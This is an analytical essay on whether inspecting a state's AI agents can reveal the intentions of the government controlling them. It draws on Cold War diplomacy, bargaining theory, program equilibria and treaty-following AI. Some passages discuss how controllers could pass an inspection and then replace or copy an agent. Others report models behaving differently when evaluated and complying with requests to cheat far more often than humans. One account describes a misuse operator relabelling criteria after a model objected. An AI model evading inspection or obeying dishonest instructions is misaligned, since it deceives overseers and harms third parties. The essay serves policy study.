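Governments have long sent representatives abroad who knew only part of what their superiors intended. Two well-documented cases suggest what a host country would have learned by reading an ambassador's mind.

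In early September 1962, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, assured Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the President's brother, that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba that could reach the United States. The President relied partly on this assurance when he told Americans that the Soviet weapons there were defensive. In October, reconnaissance photographs showed such missiles there, and on the evening of the 23rd Robert Kennedy went to the Soviet embassy to complain. According to *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (Kennedy, 1962), the ambassador's only answer was that others in Moscow had said the same and that, as far as he knew, there were still no missiles in Cuba.

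The ambassador's report to his foreign ministry is more guarded. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962), Dobrynin wrote that he had refused to discuss what his government had told him. He also passed on Kennedy's guess that even the ambassador did not know about the long-range missiles, but he did not tell Moscow whether the guess was right.

Decades later, in *Interview with Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin* (2012), Dobrynin recalled that Moscow had given all its diplomats a standard answer, that Cuba had no offensive weapons, and had told them not to go into detail. He said he had assumed that any missiles were ordinary ones for covering the sea approaches to the island. His memoirs accuse Moscow of having made him an unwitting instrument of deceit, according to the Publishers Weekly review of *In Confidence*.

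Dobrynin had an obvious motive for saying this, since the Americans had accused him of lying. But Kennedy had reached the same conclusion that night, when he was angry and might more naturally have thought the ambassador was lying. Dobrynin also says that Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister in 1962, was surprised to learn at a conference in 1989 that his ambassador had not known, because he had assumed Dobrynin knew everything.

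If Dobrynin's account is true, a perfect reading of his mind in September 1962 would have misled the Americans. They would have seen that a well-placed official sincerely believed what he was telling them, and they would have trusted his false assurance more than they did. If they were careful, they might have wondered why Moscow had given him a formula and told him not to elaborate, but that is a small clue, and they learned the truth by photographing Cuba instead.

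The photographs showed that the missiles were there, but not how far the Soviet Union would go. Military scholars quoted in Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* argue that the second question was the central one for Kennedy. Nothing in the ambassador's account suggests that Moscow had told him how far it would go.

The Japanese case is closer to inspecting an AI agent, because the Americans read the envoys' instructions. *The Investigations* (2021), a history by the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, reports that from mid-1940 codebreakers read Japan's most sensitive diplomatic messages and kept President Roosevelt informed of every turn in Japanese policy. They could not read most of the Japanese military's codes, and the diplomatic messages did not show what the military was planning.

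In November 1941 ambassador Kichisaburo Nomura and a special envoy, Saburo Kurusu, were negotiating in Washington to settle Japan's disputes with the United States. On the 22nd Tokyo told them that it had wanted an agreement by the 25th for "reasons beyond your ability to guess", but would wait until the 29th, according to a list of intercepts on the website ibiblio. Tokyo added that after that date "things are automatically going to happen", according to a summary by the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command. The envoys did not know what those things would be.

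On 28 November Tokyo told its envoys that the talks would in effect be broken off within days. They were not to give the Americans that impression, but to say that they were awaiting instructions. ibiblio (1941) reproduces the full text, with a note showing that American codebreakers translated it the same day. From then on the envoys knew they were keeping up a pretence, and anyone who read their instructions could see that.

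They still do not seem to have known how close war was. On 1 December the embassy reported to Tokyo that the United States wanted to keep negotiating, complained that Japanese quibbling was holding up the talks, and raised the subject of a leaders' meeting (*From Pearl Harbor Attack, Part 12, Exhibits of the Joint Committee*, 2024). Six days later Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet in Hawaii. After the war, Nomura told American interrogators that he had not known the navy would attack there and that senior naval officers had wanted his mission to succeed. He also said that the army and navy staffs were independent of the government and allowed no outside interference (WW2DB, *Interrogation Nav 90, Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura*, 1945). Nomura, too, had reason to distance himself from the attack, but the embassy's message of 1 December supports his account.

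The intercepts gave the Americans a date and, by 28 November, strong evidence that the negotiations were a sham. On 24 November the Navy's headquarters warned commanders that Japan might move in any direction, including towards the Philippines or Guam, and on the 27th it sent a war warning. But the Americans did not know the target, which was not in the envoys' instructions.

The controllers of an AI agent, like governments instructing diplomats, must tell it what its task requires but can withhold the rest. The Soviet government could keep its ambassador ignorant of the missiles in Cuba because he did not need to know about them to deny them. The Japanese government had to tell its envoys about the 1941 deadline because they could not otherwise have negotiated to meet it. An agent's controllers can choose what to withhold more precisely than these governments could. Gromyko, the Soviet foreign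 minister, did not know what his own ambassador knew, whereas an agent's controllers can read its context and notes before the inspectors arrive and remove whatever the task does not require.

### Plans, fallback options and redeployment

Controllers' plans, their fallback options and their willingness to redeploy may all be missing from an agent, but for different reasons.

Controllers have to make an effort to keep a plan out of an agent, and they can fail through carelessness or because the agent needs part of the plan to do its work. An agent that books trains to carry ammunition needs the date of the invasion, or at least enough information for an inspector to work it out, while an agent that guards mail servers needs neither. State B would therefore learn more from inspecting the railway agent, and state A would rather show B the mail-server agent.

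Fallback options usually need no concealment, because state A could tell its agent everything relevant to the job without mentioning them. The attack on Pearl Harbor was a fallback option while the talks lasted. Tokyo was prepared to wait if its envoys reached an agreement in time, and they could pursue one without knowing what would happen if they failed.

Someone who read messages to other Japanese embassies could have learned more. On 30 November Tokyo told its ambassador in Berlin to warn the Germans, in great secrecy, that war with Britain and the United States might come "quicker than anyone dreams". American codebreakers intercepted this message too, and it is in the same list on ibiblio. State B might similarly learn about one agent's alternatives by inspecting other agents, but it would have to find them first. AI makes finding them harder because software agents are easy to duplicate,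 as Hammond and colleagues note. Once state B has approved an agent, state A could run a copy with different instructions and a route to foreign networks.

Controllers may not have decided yet whether to redeploy an agent, so there may be no intention for an inspection to find. Patell and Guest call a related difficulty the type shift problem. In standard models of signalling, a state's type is fixed, which leaves out Rosato's worry that leaders may be replaced or change their minds. They add that a rival may expect a government's aims to become more aggressive as it nears dominance. A government's behaviour while others can resist it may also be a poor guide to what it would do if they no longer could.

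An inspection result therefore becomes less informative over time. In the most reassuring of the uncertain cases above, a clean inspection lowers the chance of aggression to 4%. Suppose that each year a restrained government has a 10% chance of becoming aggressive, or of losing power to people who are, and that aggressive governments never become restrained. The chance of aggression is then about 14% after one year and back at 30% after three. The figures are invented, and the assumption that aggressive governments never become restrained is pessimistic, but even a perfect and honest inspection would need to be repeated.

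Dobrynin ran into this problem on the evening of 23 October. On his way out, Robert Kennedy asked what orders the captains of the Soviet ships bound for Cuba had. The ambassador replied that their earlier orders were not to let anyone stop or search them, and that as far as he knew these had not changed. His answer was probably honest, but the President had just announced a blockade, and only the leaders in Moscow could say what the captains would do next.

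### What does not follow from the argument

Inspection is still useful despite these limits. A perfect inspection would show state B what this agent would do in a crisis. If aggressive controllers sometimes fail to imitate restrained ones, a clean result is also some evidence of restrained intentions, as the table shows. A result that isn't clean can be much stronger evidence. If inspectors found a plan of attack in the agent's notes, state A could hardly claim that all governments keep such plans in their agents' notes.

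State B may not need much reassurance either. Patell and Guest argue that a rival's fears depend on several uncertain beliefs, including whether AI can give one country an overwhelming advantage, so a moderate increase in confidence might be enough to keep the rival from starting a preventive war. They also point out that restraint may not have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up. If so, a fall from 30% to 18% could matter a great deal.

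The argument also does not show that controllers are usually hostile. The 30% in the example was an assumption about state A before the inspection. If state B had started from 2%, it would have stayed at 2% after a clean inspection that both kinds of controllers would pass. A restrained government would show the same clean agent as an aggressive one, so seeing that agent gives an official in state B no reason to conclude that state A is probably aggressive.

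## The case that a binding agent makes intentions matter less

A clean inspection may leave state B as unsure about state A's intentions as before, but B's safety depends on what A does. If A has handed its network operations to an agent that will not attack, and A cannot change or replace that agent, B is safe from attack through those networks even if A's leaders want a war. On this view, B should use the inspection to predict what the agent will do, and then ask how hard it would be for A to change or replace it.

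### Decisions that nobody can take back

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) how people can gain by giving up their freedom of choice through such ties. One of his examples is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows that he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller now knows that the buyer will not go above $16,000, though he has learned nothing new about how much the buyer wants the house.

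An agent can bind the party it serves, as the bet does. Suppose the buyer is an employee whose board of directors has authorised him to pay at most $16,000. If the board cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows this, the seller has no reason to haggle. Schelling gives two reasons why an agent may be binding. First, its instructions may be hard to change and visible to the other side, as with a messenger whom new orders cannot reach in time. Second, the agent may have motives of its own. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. An AI agent might bind A through standing instructions that A could not quickly change, or through scruples that training had put into its weights.

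This gives B a reason to care about restraints on A's agent that don't depend on A's wishes. In an earlier example, a private firm had trained A's agent to refuse any action that would disable a hospital, and B could infer little about the defence ministry from that. But if the ministry has no other agent and cannot retrain this one, that training protects B's hospitals whatever the ministry wants.

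Schelling points out that a commitment is useless unless the other side can see and understand it. An inspection could solve this problem for A. He adds that the parties to a commitment can undo it. The seller could find the man who took the bet and offer him a modest sum to cancel it. If the man refuses, the seller can threaten to sell the house for $16,000, which would leave the man with nothing. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation costs too much.

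Most of Schelling's examples are about getting a better deal, not reassuring anyone, and people could use binding agents to get better deals too. He imagines two people bargaining by letter, each able to make a final offer that binds them as soon as they sign it. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they lose a sale that both wanted. Two states whose agents had unalterable orders to retaliate could reach a similar deadlock.

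Schelling (1980) describes the reassuring use in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A country about to acquire an irresistible weapon for surprise attack may have good reason to renounce it, if it can find a way to do so, because a desperate enemy might otherwise strike first while it still has a chance. A would be in much the same position if B thought A's agents were about to become that powerful.

### What the other side can see of the contract

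Economists have studied delegation mainly in firms, where owners hire managers to compete for them. A manager's contract can change how the firm competes, but its effect on rivals depends on whether they can see the contract and whether anyone can change it afterwards.

A simplified version of a game in Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information* shows why. A newcomer is deciding whether to enter a market. The newcomer earns 0 if it stays out, 2 if it enters and the established firm shares the market, and −1 if it enters and the established firm starts a price war. Suppose the established firm earns 6 alone, 3 if it shares the market and 1 in a price war. It would like to deter the newcomer by threatening a price war, but once the newcomer has entered, the established firm earns more by sharing. The newcomer knows this, so it enters.

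Now the established firm signs a contract to pay a bank 3 if it ever shares the market. Sharing would then earn it 0 and a price war would earn it 1, so it would fight. If the newcomer can see the contract and nobody can change it, the newcomer stays out. The established firm earns 6 and never has to pay the bank.

Visible contracts can support cooperation as well as threats. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when players act through delegates and everyone knows the delegates' contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the game's only equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing course alone, and the kind used in the paper also rules out empty threats. Peace between A and B could be Pareto-optimal, but so could many lopsided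 settlements.

If the newcomer cannot see the contract, the established firm can claim to have signed one whether it has or not. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that under certain conditions unobservable contracts cannot serve as commitments, in the sense that the game has the same equilibrium outcomes with or without them. The conditions are that everyone knows a contract exists that solves the usual problems of managing an employee, and that owner and manager have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects that these conditions usually fail. When they do, terms that an owner writes only to motivate a manager or share risk with one may also bind the firm against its rivals. Similarly, training that a state wanted only to make its agent reliable might accidentally bind the state.

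Even under Katz's conditions, hidden contracts are sometimes useful. In one equilibrium of the entry game, the newcomer stays out because it expects a price war, so the established firm never has to prove that it would fight. Gerratana and Koçkesen cite later work showing that hidden contracts can make this outcome credible. But the newcomer may just as reasonably expect no contract and enter. Without an inspection, B would be in the newcomer's position, unable to know which expectation about A's agent is right.

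Secret renegotiation is the case most like redeployment after an inspection. Suppose the newcomer has seen the contract and entered anyway. If the contract stands, the established firm fights and earns 1, and the bank gets nothing. If the firm pays the bank 1 to cancel the contract, it can share the market and have 2 left after the payment. Both gain, so they will cancel it, and a newcomer who foresees this will ignore the contract. Gerratana and Koçkesen conclude that a contract can bind only if there is some friction in renegotiating it.

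The friction may come from ignorance. In their full model, the bank cannot see the established firm's costs, so it cannot tell what a new contract is worth and may reject one that would benefit it. This preserves only part of the threat, because a firm with high costs still ends up sharing the market. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, consider two principals whose agents know things that the principals do not. The principals announce contracts publicly but can always renegotiate them in secret. The announcements can still act as commitments, depending on how each agent's best action changes with the other's and on how directly each principal gains or loses from what its opponent does. Surprisingly, this effect in their model depends on renegotiation being possible.

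The timing of renegotiation also matters. In an example with two competing firms, *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* shows that contracts keep their strategic value if the parties renegotiate them before the contracts become common knowledge. Likewise, B has no reason to mind how often A rewrites its agent before the inspectors arrive, as long as A stops afterwards.

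A human delegate, such as a manager or a banker, has to agree to a new contract and may refuse, whereas an AI agent's operators can replace its instructions without its agreement. If A controls all of the agent's software, the friction in these models is missing, and something else has to stop A from changing or replacing the agent it showed. There may still be friction if another party, such as the developer, holds the weights and has to approve changes.

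### Programs that read each other

Software also has an advantage over human delegates because other software can read it. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on John von Neumann's idea that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that it or another program can read and compare. In Tennenholtz's games, each player submits a program to a shared computer, and the program chooses the player's moves.

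He applies this to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which two players do badly when each does what is best for itself. Suppose A and B can each cooperate by leaving the other's networks alone or defect by attacking them. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

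A does better by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1. Hidden contracts would not help under Katz's conditions, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

Now suppose both submit a program with the instruction "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect." The programs match, so both cooperate and each side gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. The same is true for B, so neither side has a reason to switch, and the two programs form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

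B learns hardly anything about A's wishes from this. Both sides would rather have 5 than 3, and a ruthless government submits the same program as a friendly one. This is pooling, which made inspection useless as evidence of intentions, but here B gets its 3 from either kind. B only has to know that A prefers mutual peace to mutual attack, because a government that wanted to ruin B whatever the harm to itself would not be deterred by losing 2. Tennenholtz assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* drops this assumption and claims to be the first study of program equilibrium under private information.

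Tennenholtz also proves that programs can support any outcome of the players' possible strategies, including random ones, that gives every player at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the other players can force on it, which is 1 in this game. Some of these outcomes are unfair. If A attacks half the time and B never does, A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B still gets more than 1, so a suitable pair of programs could hold B to this arrangement. A strong state might use transparent agents to lock in its advantage.

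The scheme fails if one side can change its program after the comparison. A could submit the standard program, so that B's program finds a match and cooperates, and then substitute a program that always defects before the moves take effect. A would get 5 and B would get 0. If B foresees this, it will defect whatever A submits, and both sides will get 1 again. Tennenholtz's game does not allow this switch, because the computer runs the same programs that it compares and the players carry out what the programs choose. By contrast, when one state inspects another's agent, months could pass between the inspection and the agent's actions.

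Identical copies are also impractical for states. A single different character would turn cooperation into defection, and A and B would be unlikely to agree to run the same agent. A program could instead simulate the other to see what it would do, which is closer to how inspectors test behaviour. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that simulating programs cannot reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem without shared random numbers.

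B's inspectors would also have to predict how a neural network behaves, whereas comparing two files requires no understanding of them. Better inspection tools matter more for this prediction than for working out A's intentions. Even the best tool in *AuditBench* missed many of the planted behaviours, and an undetected disposition to attack would defeat the purpose of binding A to the agent.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

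In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose a binding agent for states. It would obey its government except where an instruction or action would breach a named treaty. They adapt a proposal by O'Keefe and others for "law-following AI", agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse to violate applicable legal duties. The treaty version is narrower because the agent has to follow only a text that the states concerned have agreed to.

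Suppose A and B have signed a treaty that forbids attacks on each other's electricity grids, and an officer in A orders the agent to shut down a computer in B. In one possible design, the agent would write out a legal analysis before acting. It would check whether the order might raise a treaty issue, find the relevant article and consider plausible readings of it. If the text was unclear, it might consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitration body set up under the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty. It would refuse the order if the risk was higher than the treaty allowed, but would still follow the officer's other orders.

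If this worked, B would know that the agents covered by the treaty would not attack its grid, either on their own initiative or on a direct order. Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about "henchmen", agents loyal to their government but not to the law, which might break a treaty without orders because they judged that their government would benefit. B could hardly distinguish such an act from one that A's leaders had ordered, and might assume that they had ordered it. Even if A's leaders had meant to keep the treaty, they would then have trouble convincing anyone. Maas and Olasunkanmi also hope that building the restriction into the agent would reduce the need for intrusive inspections.

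Maas and Olasunkanmi argue partly that human officials already restrain states to some degree, and that a state loses this restraint when it replaces its officials with ordinary agents. Some officials object to unlawful orders or leak them to the press, and others fear prosecution or foreign sanctions. Fewer of these reasons to refuse would apply to an agent without legal constraints. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which delegating to machines increased dishonesty and machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. A treaty-following agent might therefore restore a protection that B used to have without asking for it.

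The proposal depends on abilities that current systems only partly have. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written legal arguments in a 2025 international moot court competition. The arguments received average to superior scores, a few nearly perfect, but the judges found the substantive legal analysis weak. Training might also fail to constrain models reliably. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that models may adjust their behaviour when they detect that they are being evaluated, and that some have violated clear prohibitions that conflicted with their goals.

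An agent may also not reason about law the way it appears to. In one experiment, models correctly described how to establish a rule of customary international law, which lawyers derive from what states do and accept as binding. But when the experimenters asked how the models had reached their own answers, they found that the models had relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit organisations. Training on human approval can also make models favour what their users want to hear, so A's agent and B's agent might reach opposite readings of the treaty, each favouring its own side.

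One practical response to doubts about how the agents reason, which Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss, is for the parties to stress-test them until both accept their verdicts. People already treat human judges somewhat like this, looking for consistent rulings because nobody can read a judge's mind. This seems reasonable, but only if the tests are hard for the agent to recognise. Stress-testing also doesn't show whether A will still be using the same agent next month, and a treaty-following agent can refuse an order only if A has to give the order to that agent. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that states would have to verify that agents stay deployed with the agreed instructions, and that a government could evade a treaty covering only some of its agents by using those of another department.

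### What it costs to replace the agent

Suppose A has aggressive controllers and has shown B's inspectors an agent that refuses to attack. The controllers could later replace the agent and launch a surprise attack worth 10 to them, while staying peaceful is worth 0. The work of replacing it, along with any disruption to A's networks, would reduce their gain by 2, 8 or 12. That leaves them with 8, 2 or −2, so they will attack in the first two cases but keep the agent in the third.

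Aggressive controllers also choose, before the inspection, whether to imitate restrained ones by installing the peaceful agent or to be openly hostile, for instance by deploying an agent plainly built for attack. They will imitate only if that is worth more to them. Open hostility might be worth 4 if A's neighbours give in to threats, or −2 if the neighbours respond with sanctions and alliances.

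| Cost of replacing the agent | Best result after imitating | If open hostility pays 4 | If open hostility pays −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8, by attacking | Imitate, then attack | Imitate, then attack |
| 8 | 2, by attacking | Be openly hostile | Imitate, then attack |
| 12 | 0, by staying peaceful | Be openly hostile | Imitate, never attack |

Suppose again that B initially sees a 30% chance that A's controllers are aggressive, and that restrained controllers always install the peaceful agent and keep it. If open hostility gives aggressive controllers a payoff of 4 and replacing the agent subtracts 8 or 12, they do not install the peaceful agent, so a clean inspection lowers the chance of aggression to zero. If replacement subtracts only 2, they install the peaceful agent and replace it after the inspection, so B faces a 30% chance of a surprise attack even when the inspection is clean.

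If the payoff from open hostility is −2, aggressive controllers imitate non-aggressive ones at every replacement cost, so a clean inspection always leaves a 30% chance that the controllers are aggressive. The chance of an attack is also 30% when the replacement cost is 2 or 8, but it is zero when the cost is 12. B is then safe even though aggressive controllers still want to attack. The information-theoretic argument still holds, because B has learned nothing about the controllers' type.

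A high replacement cost could also protect B against changes of government. Evidence about intentions becomes outdated when leaders change their minds or lose office, but new leaders would face the same replacement cost of 12 as the old ones. A binding agent might therefore help with Fearon's commitment problem, which cannot be solved by knowing what a rival wants now.

These results assume that B knows the cost of replacement. Suppose open hostility has a payoff of −2, and B thinks that replacement costs of 2 and 12 are equally likely. After a clean inspection, there is a 30% chance that the controllers are aggressive and an even chance that the cost is low enough for them to attack, so the risk of attack is 15%. B cannot find out the cost by asking A, because A wants B to believe it is 12 either way.

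The model also assumes that B cannot detect a replacement in time to respond, which may make B's position look worse than it is. If B noticed the change early enough to prepare its defences, the attack might be worth only 1 to A, and even a replacement cost of 2 would deter it. Frequent checks could make up for a low replacement cost, provided each left A too little time to replace the agent and attack before the next one.

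Finally, the agent has to be A's only means of attack. If A has a team of human hackers who could do the same damage at a cost of 1, A would gain 9 by attacking, however expensive the agent is to replace. The cost of attacking is the cost of A's cheapest option, which may be low if that option is software that is easy to copy and re-instruct.

Intentions still matter even if all three assumptions hold. The safe case depends on an attack being worth less than 12 to A. If a crisis raised its value to 15, the same controllers would replace the agent and gain 3 overall. B therefore needs some idea of how much an attack could ever be worth to A, even though it does not need to know whether A plans one.

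Schelling describes the same difficulty with hostages. He imagines the United States sending all its five-year-olds to kindergartens in the Soviet Union as a guarantee against an American surprise attack. He thinks the Soviet government could hardly give a similar guarantee, because even if fear of harming its own children would restrain it, convincing Americans of this would be nearly impossible.

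A high replacement cost also burdens peaceful governments, because agents develop faults. If A has a one-in-four chance of having to replace its agent for innocent reasons, a cost of 12 means an expected loss of 3. A restrained government will accept this only if reassuring B is worth more to it than that. US Army Cyber Command, which retrains its agents as problems appear, would probably find such a restriction hard to work under. One compromise would be to let A change the agent at low cost while B's inspectors are present and impose the high cost only on secret changes, but B would then have to inspect every new version.

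## The case that agents carry evidence about their controllers

Even with a binding agent, B would still need a rough idea of the most an attack could be worth to A, and B might get one from the agent itself. The argument that intentions stay hidden assumed that aggressive controllers can leave their plans out of an agent and still get good work from it. That is plausible for an agent that guards mail servers, but less so for one that sets priorities and makes decisions on its controllers' behalf, because it must know what they want in order to do this well.

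### What a useful agent needs to know

Suppose an intruder reaches a computer that controls a power station in A, and disconnecting the computer would black out a town. A's agent has to weigh the blackout against the intrusion. If the defence ministry foresaw the problem, the agent's standing instructions contain a rule about it. If not, the agent asks the operator on the night shift and logs the answer. After a year of such incidents, B's inspectors could read thousands of small decisions that A's officials made under pressure.

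Some of those decisions would be refusals. If the agent proposed forty times to strike back at a foreign machine and the operators refused every time, B would have evidence of restraint from people who were thinking about their own network, not B. Permissions can be evidence too. A ministry that gives its agent access to the control systems of B's railways has prepared for something, even if no record states the purpose.

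An agent's records may also be more complete than a human official's files. Officials learn what their superiors want by working alongside them, and much of it is never written down. A model starts each run with only its training and its context, so controllers who want their wishes to carry over between runs have to write them down.

People with a good deal to hide have revealed their aims in the files and instructions they gave a model. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Operators of some influence campaigns kept their political doctrine in files and reused them almost word for word in hundreds of sessions. One Russian-speaking operator supplied a radio station in the Central African Republic with stories that were meant to look local. The operator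 told the model to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories, and had it draft staff contracts that required loyalty to Russia.

The operator also used the model to score employees' articles. When the model pointed out the political slant of the criteria, the operator relabelled them in neutral terms and kept the scoring. In another request, the operator asked for text naming real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, but the model refused. The records therefore contain evidence of one intention that the operator tried to disguise and another that it never managed to carry out. An honest radio station would have left very different records, so in this case the agent held a lot of information about its controller.

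However, the operator was hiding from the station's listeners and not preparing for an inspection, whereas A would know that B was coming. Anthropic also infers from the reused templates and standing instructions that most of the planning happened before anyone typed a prompt. The model received the results of that planning but not the discussions behind it.

### From the goal back to the purpose

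Inspectors who have read an agent's instructions still have to work out why someone wrote them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version of this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They were worried about robots that follow a reward function, a formula for scoring outcomes, too literally. In one example, a robot has to cross terrain to reach a target. Its designer thinks about grass and dirt but not lava, so the formula includes no penalty for lava, and a robot that followed it literally would drive through the lava.

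Their solution is for the robot to treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wants. The robot infers which goals would have led a sensible designer to choose this formula for the terrain the designer had in mind. A designer who hated lava and one who didn't mind it would have written the same formula, since neither expected the robot to encounter lava. The robot should therefore remain uncertain about how its designer feels about lava, and a cautious robot will go around it.

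B's inspectors could reason about A in a similar way. The model assumes that designers tend to choose goals that serve their purpose, but sometimes choose badly:

P(goal | purpose) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well an agent with this goal would serve the purpose in the situations the designer expects. β measures how reliably designers pick the better goal. If β is 0, they choose at random.

Suppose A's ministry can give its agent a narrow goal of blocking intrusions into A's networks, or a broad goal that also includes listing weaknesses in the software that runs power grids. A defender might want such a list, because A has a power grid too, but an attacker would want it more. The table gives invented values for V and the resulting probabilities if β is 1.

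| Goal | Value to a defender | Value to an attacker | Chance that a defender chooses it | Chance that an attacker chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3 | 1 | 73% | 12% |
| Broad | 2 | 3 | 27% | 88% |

If B initially thinks there is a 30% chance that A is planning an attack, finding the broad goal raises that estimate to 58%, and finding the narrow goal lowers it to 7%. The result depends on how competent B thinks A's designers are. With β at 3, finding the broad goal would raise B's estimate to 90%, because a careful defender would hardly ever choose that goal by mistake.

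Omissions are hard to interpret for the same reason as the missing penalty for lava. If the instructions contain no rule about B's hospitals, the ministry may want to be free to attack them, or nobody may have thought of them. B can treat the omission as deliberate only if it has reason to believe the ministry considered the question.

A bigger difficulty is that the designer in the 2017 paper is only trying to make a robot behave well, whereas A's ministry may choose a goal for the inspectors to find. If half of all attackers always choose the narrow goal for this reason, finding it lowers the chance of an attack only to 25%. If all of them do, finding it raises the chance to 37%, because some defenders choose the broad goal. But in this example, an attacker who picks the narrow goal to conceal its intentions gets an agent worth 1 instead of 3. The optimistic case is strongest where this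 loss is large and unavoidable. A could avoid it by giving the broad goal to a second agent that B never sees.

Controllers also reveal something by which agent they choose, even if its instructions are bland. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who choose between an AI that can only cooperate and one that leaves them free to cheat. Others can see which AI they chose but not their preferences, and a selfish person who chooses the restricted AI to look cooperative gives up the freedom to cheat. Choosing the unrestricted AI may therefore count against a person. If 30% of governments were aggressive, and half of the restrained governments but none of the aggressive ones chose a restricted agent, a government with an unrestricted agent would have a 46% chance of being aggressive. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because real governments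 have many innocent reasons to keep their options open.

### Getting dishonesty without ordering it

The optimistic case has so far assumed that controllers tell their agents what they want, but people who want something disreputable may prefer to let the agent infer it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

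In the first study, 597 people watched ten rolls of a die. For each roll, they earned as many cents as the number reported, so they earned the most by reporting sixes. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other participants left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll. Others chose training examples in which an earlier player had been honest, had cheated now and then, or had always reported a six. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study with 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Honesty rates were very similar in the two studies.

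| How people reported | Share who were honest | What an inspector would find |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | No instructions |
| By explicit rules | About 75% | A rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6" |
| By training examples | About 50% | A choice of examples |
| By setting a goal | About 15% | A dial turned some way towards profit |

People cheated most when their instructions were least explicit, which Köbis and colleagues explain by people's wish to think of themselves as honest. Someone who writes a rule that turns ones into sixes can hardly keep that self-image, but someone who sets a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program and claim not to have known what it would do.

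An inspector with access to these dials would still have caught most of the cheats, because one setting was plainly honest and anyone who chose another was asking for something else. Outside the laboratory, there is often no plainly honest setting. A company that tells its pricing agent to maximise profit may be hoping for an illegal cartel, or may just be stating the ordinary aim of a business. Honest and dishonest firms would use the same words, so an inspector could not tell them apart by the instruction. An inspector would learn similarly little about A from "Keep our networks safe by whatever means work best".

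States are more likely to instruct their agents in ordinary language than with dials, and the results for ordinary language better support the case that agents carry evidence about their controllers. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a language model. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules. Some people used vague hints. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

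Readers sometimes disagreed about what such instructions meant. A language model judged 26% of them dishonest, close to the writers' own figure, but independent human readers judged 40% dishonest. Most of the gap between the human readers and the writers concerned partial cheating, which the readers saw in 25% of instructions and the writers admitted in 10%. The writers may have judged themselves too kindly, or the readers may have been too suspicious. B's inspectors would have the same difficulty with every ambiguous sentence in A's files, and would have more reason to be suspicious.

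In a fourth study, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. On average, they intended language models to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%. This small difference in intentions was statistically reliable, but neither the human readers nor the language model found a reliable difference between the instructions written for language models and those written for human agents.

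The human and machine agents differed much more than the instructions they received. According to the Max Planck Institute, when people received fully dishonest requests, such as "please cheat for the maximum", 42% complied in the die-roll task and 26% in the tax task, although the researchers paid them for following instructions. GPT-4, the language model in the main comparison, complied in 93% and 61% of cases. A human agent who refuses a dishonest order may later testify about it. A language model is more likely to obey, but the order stays in its context or logs if anyone keeps them. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that delegation to machines may leave more evidence than delegation to people.

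The researchers also added warnings to the most dishonest requests. All of the warnings made GPT-4 less dishonest. Three newer models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, mostly kept cheating at dice unless the request ended with an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls. A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness was not enough. If current models behave the same way, B's inspectors should give little weight to general principles in A's standing instructions and more to a specific prohibition, ideally after testing whether the agent obeys it.

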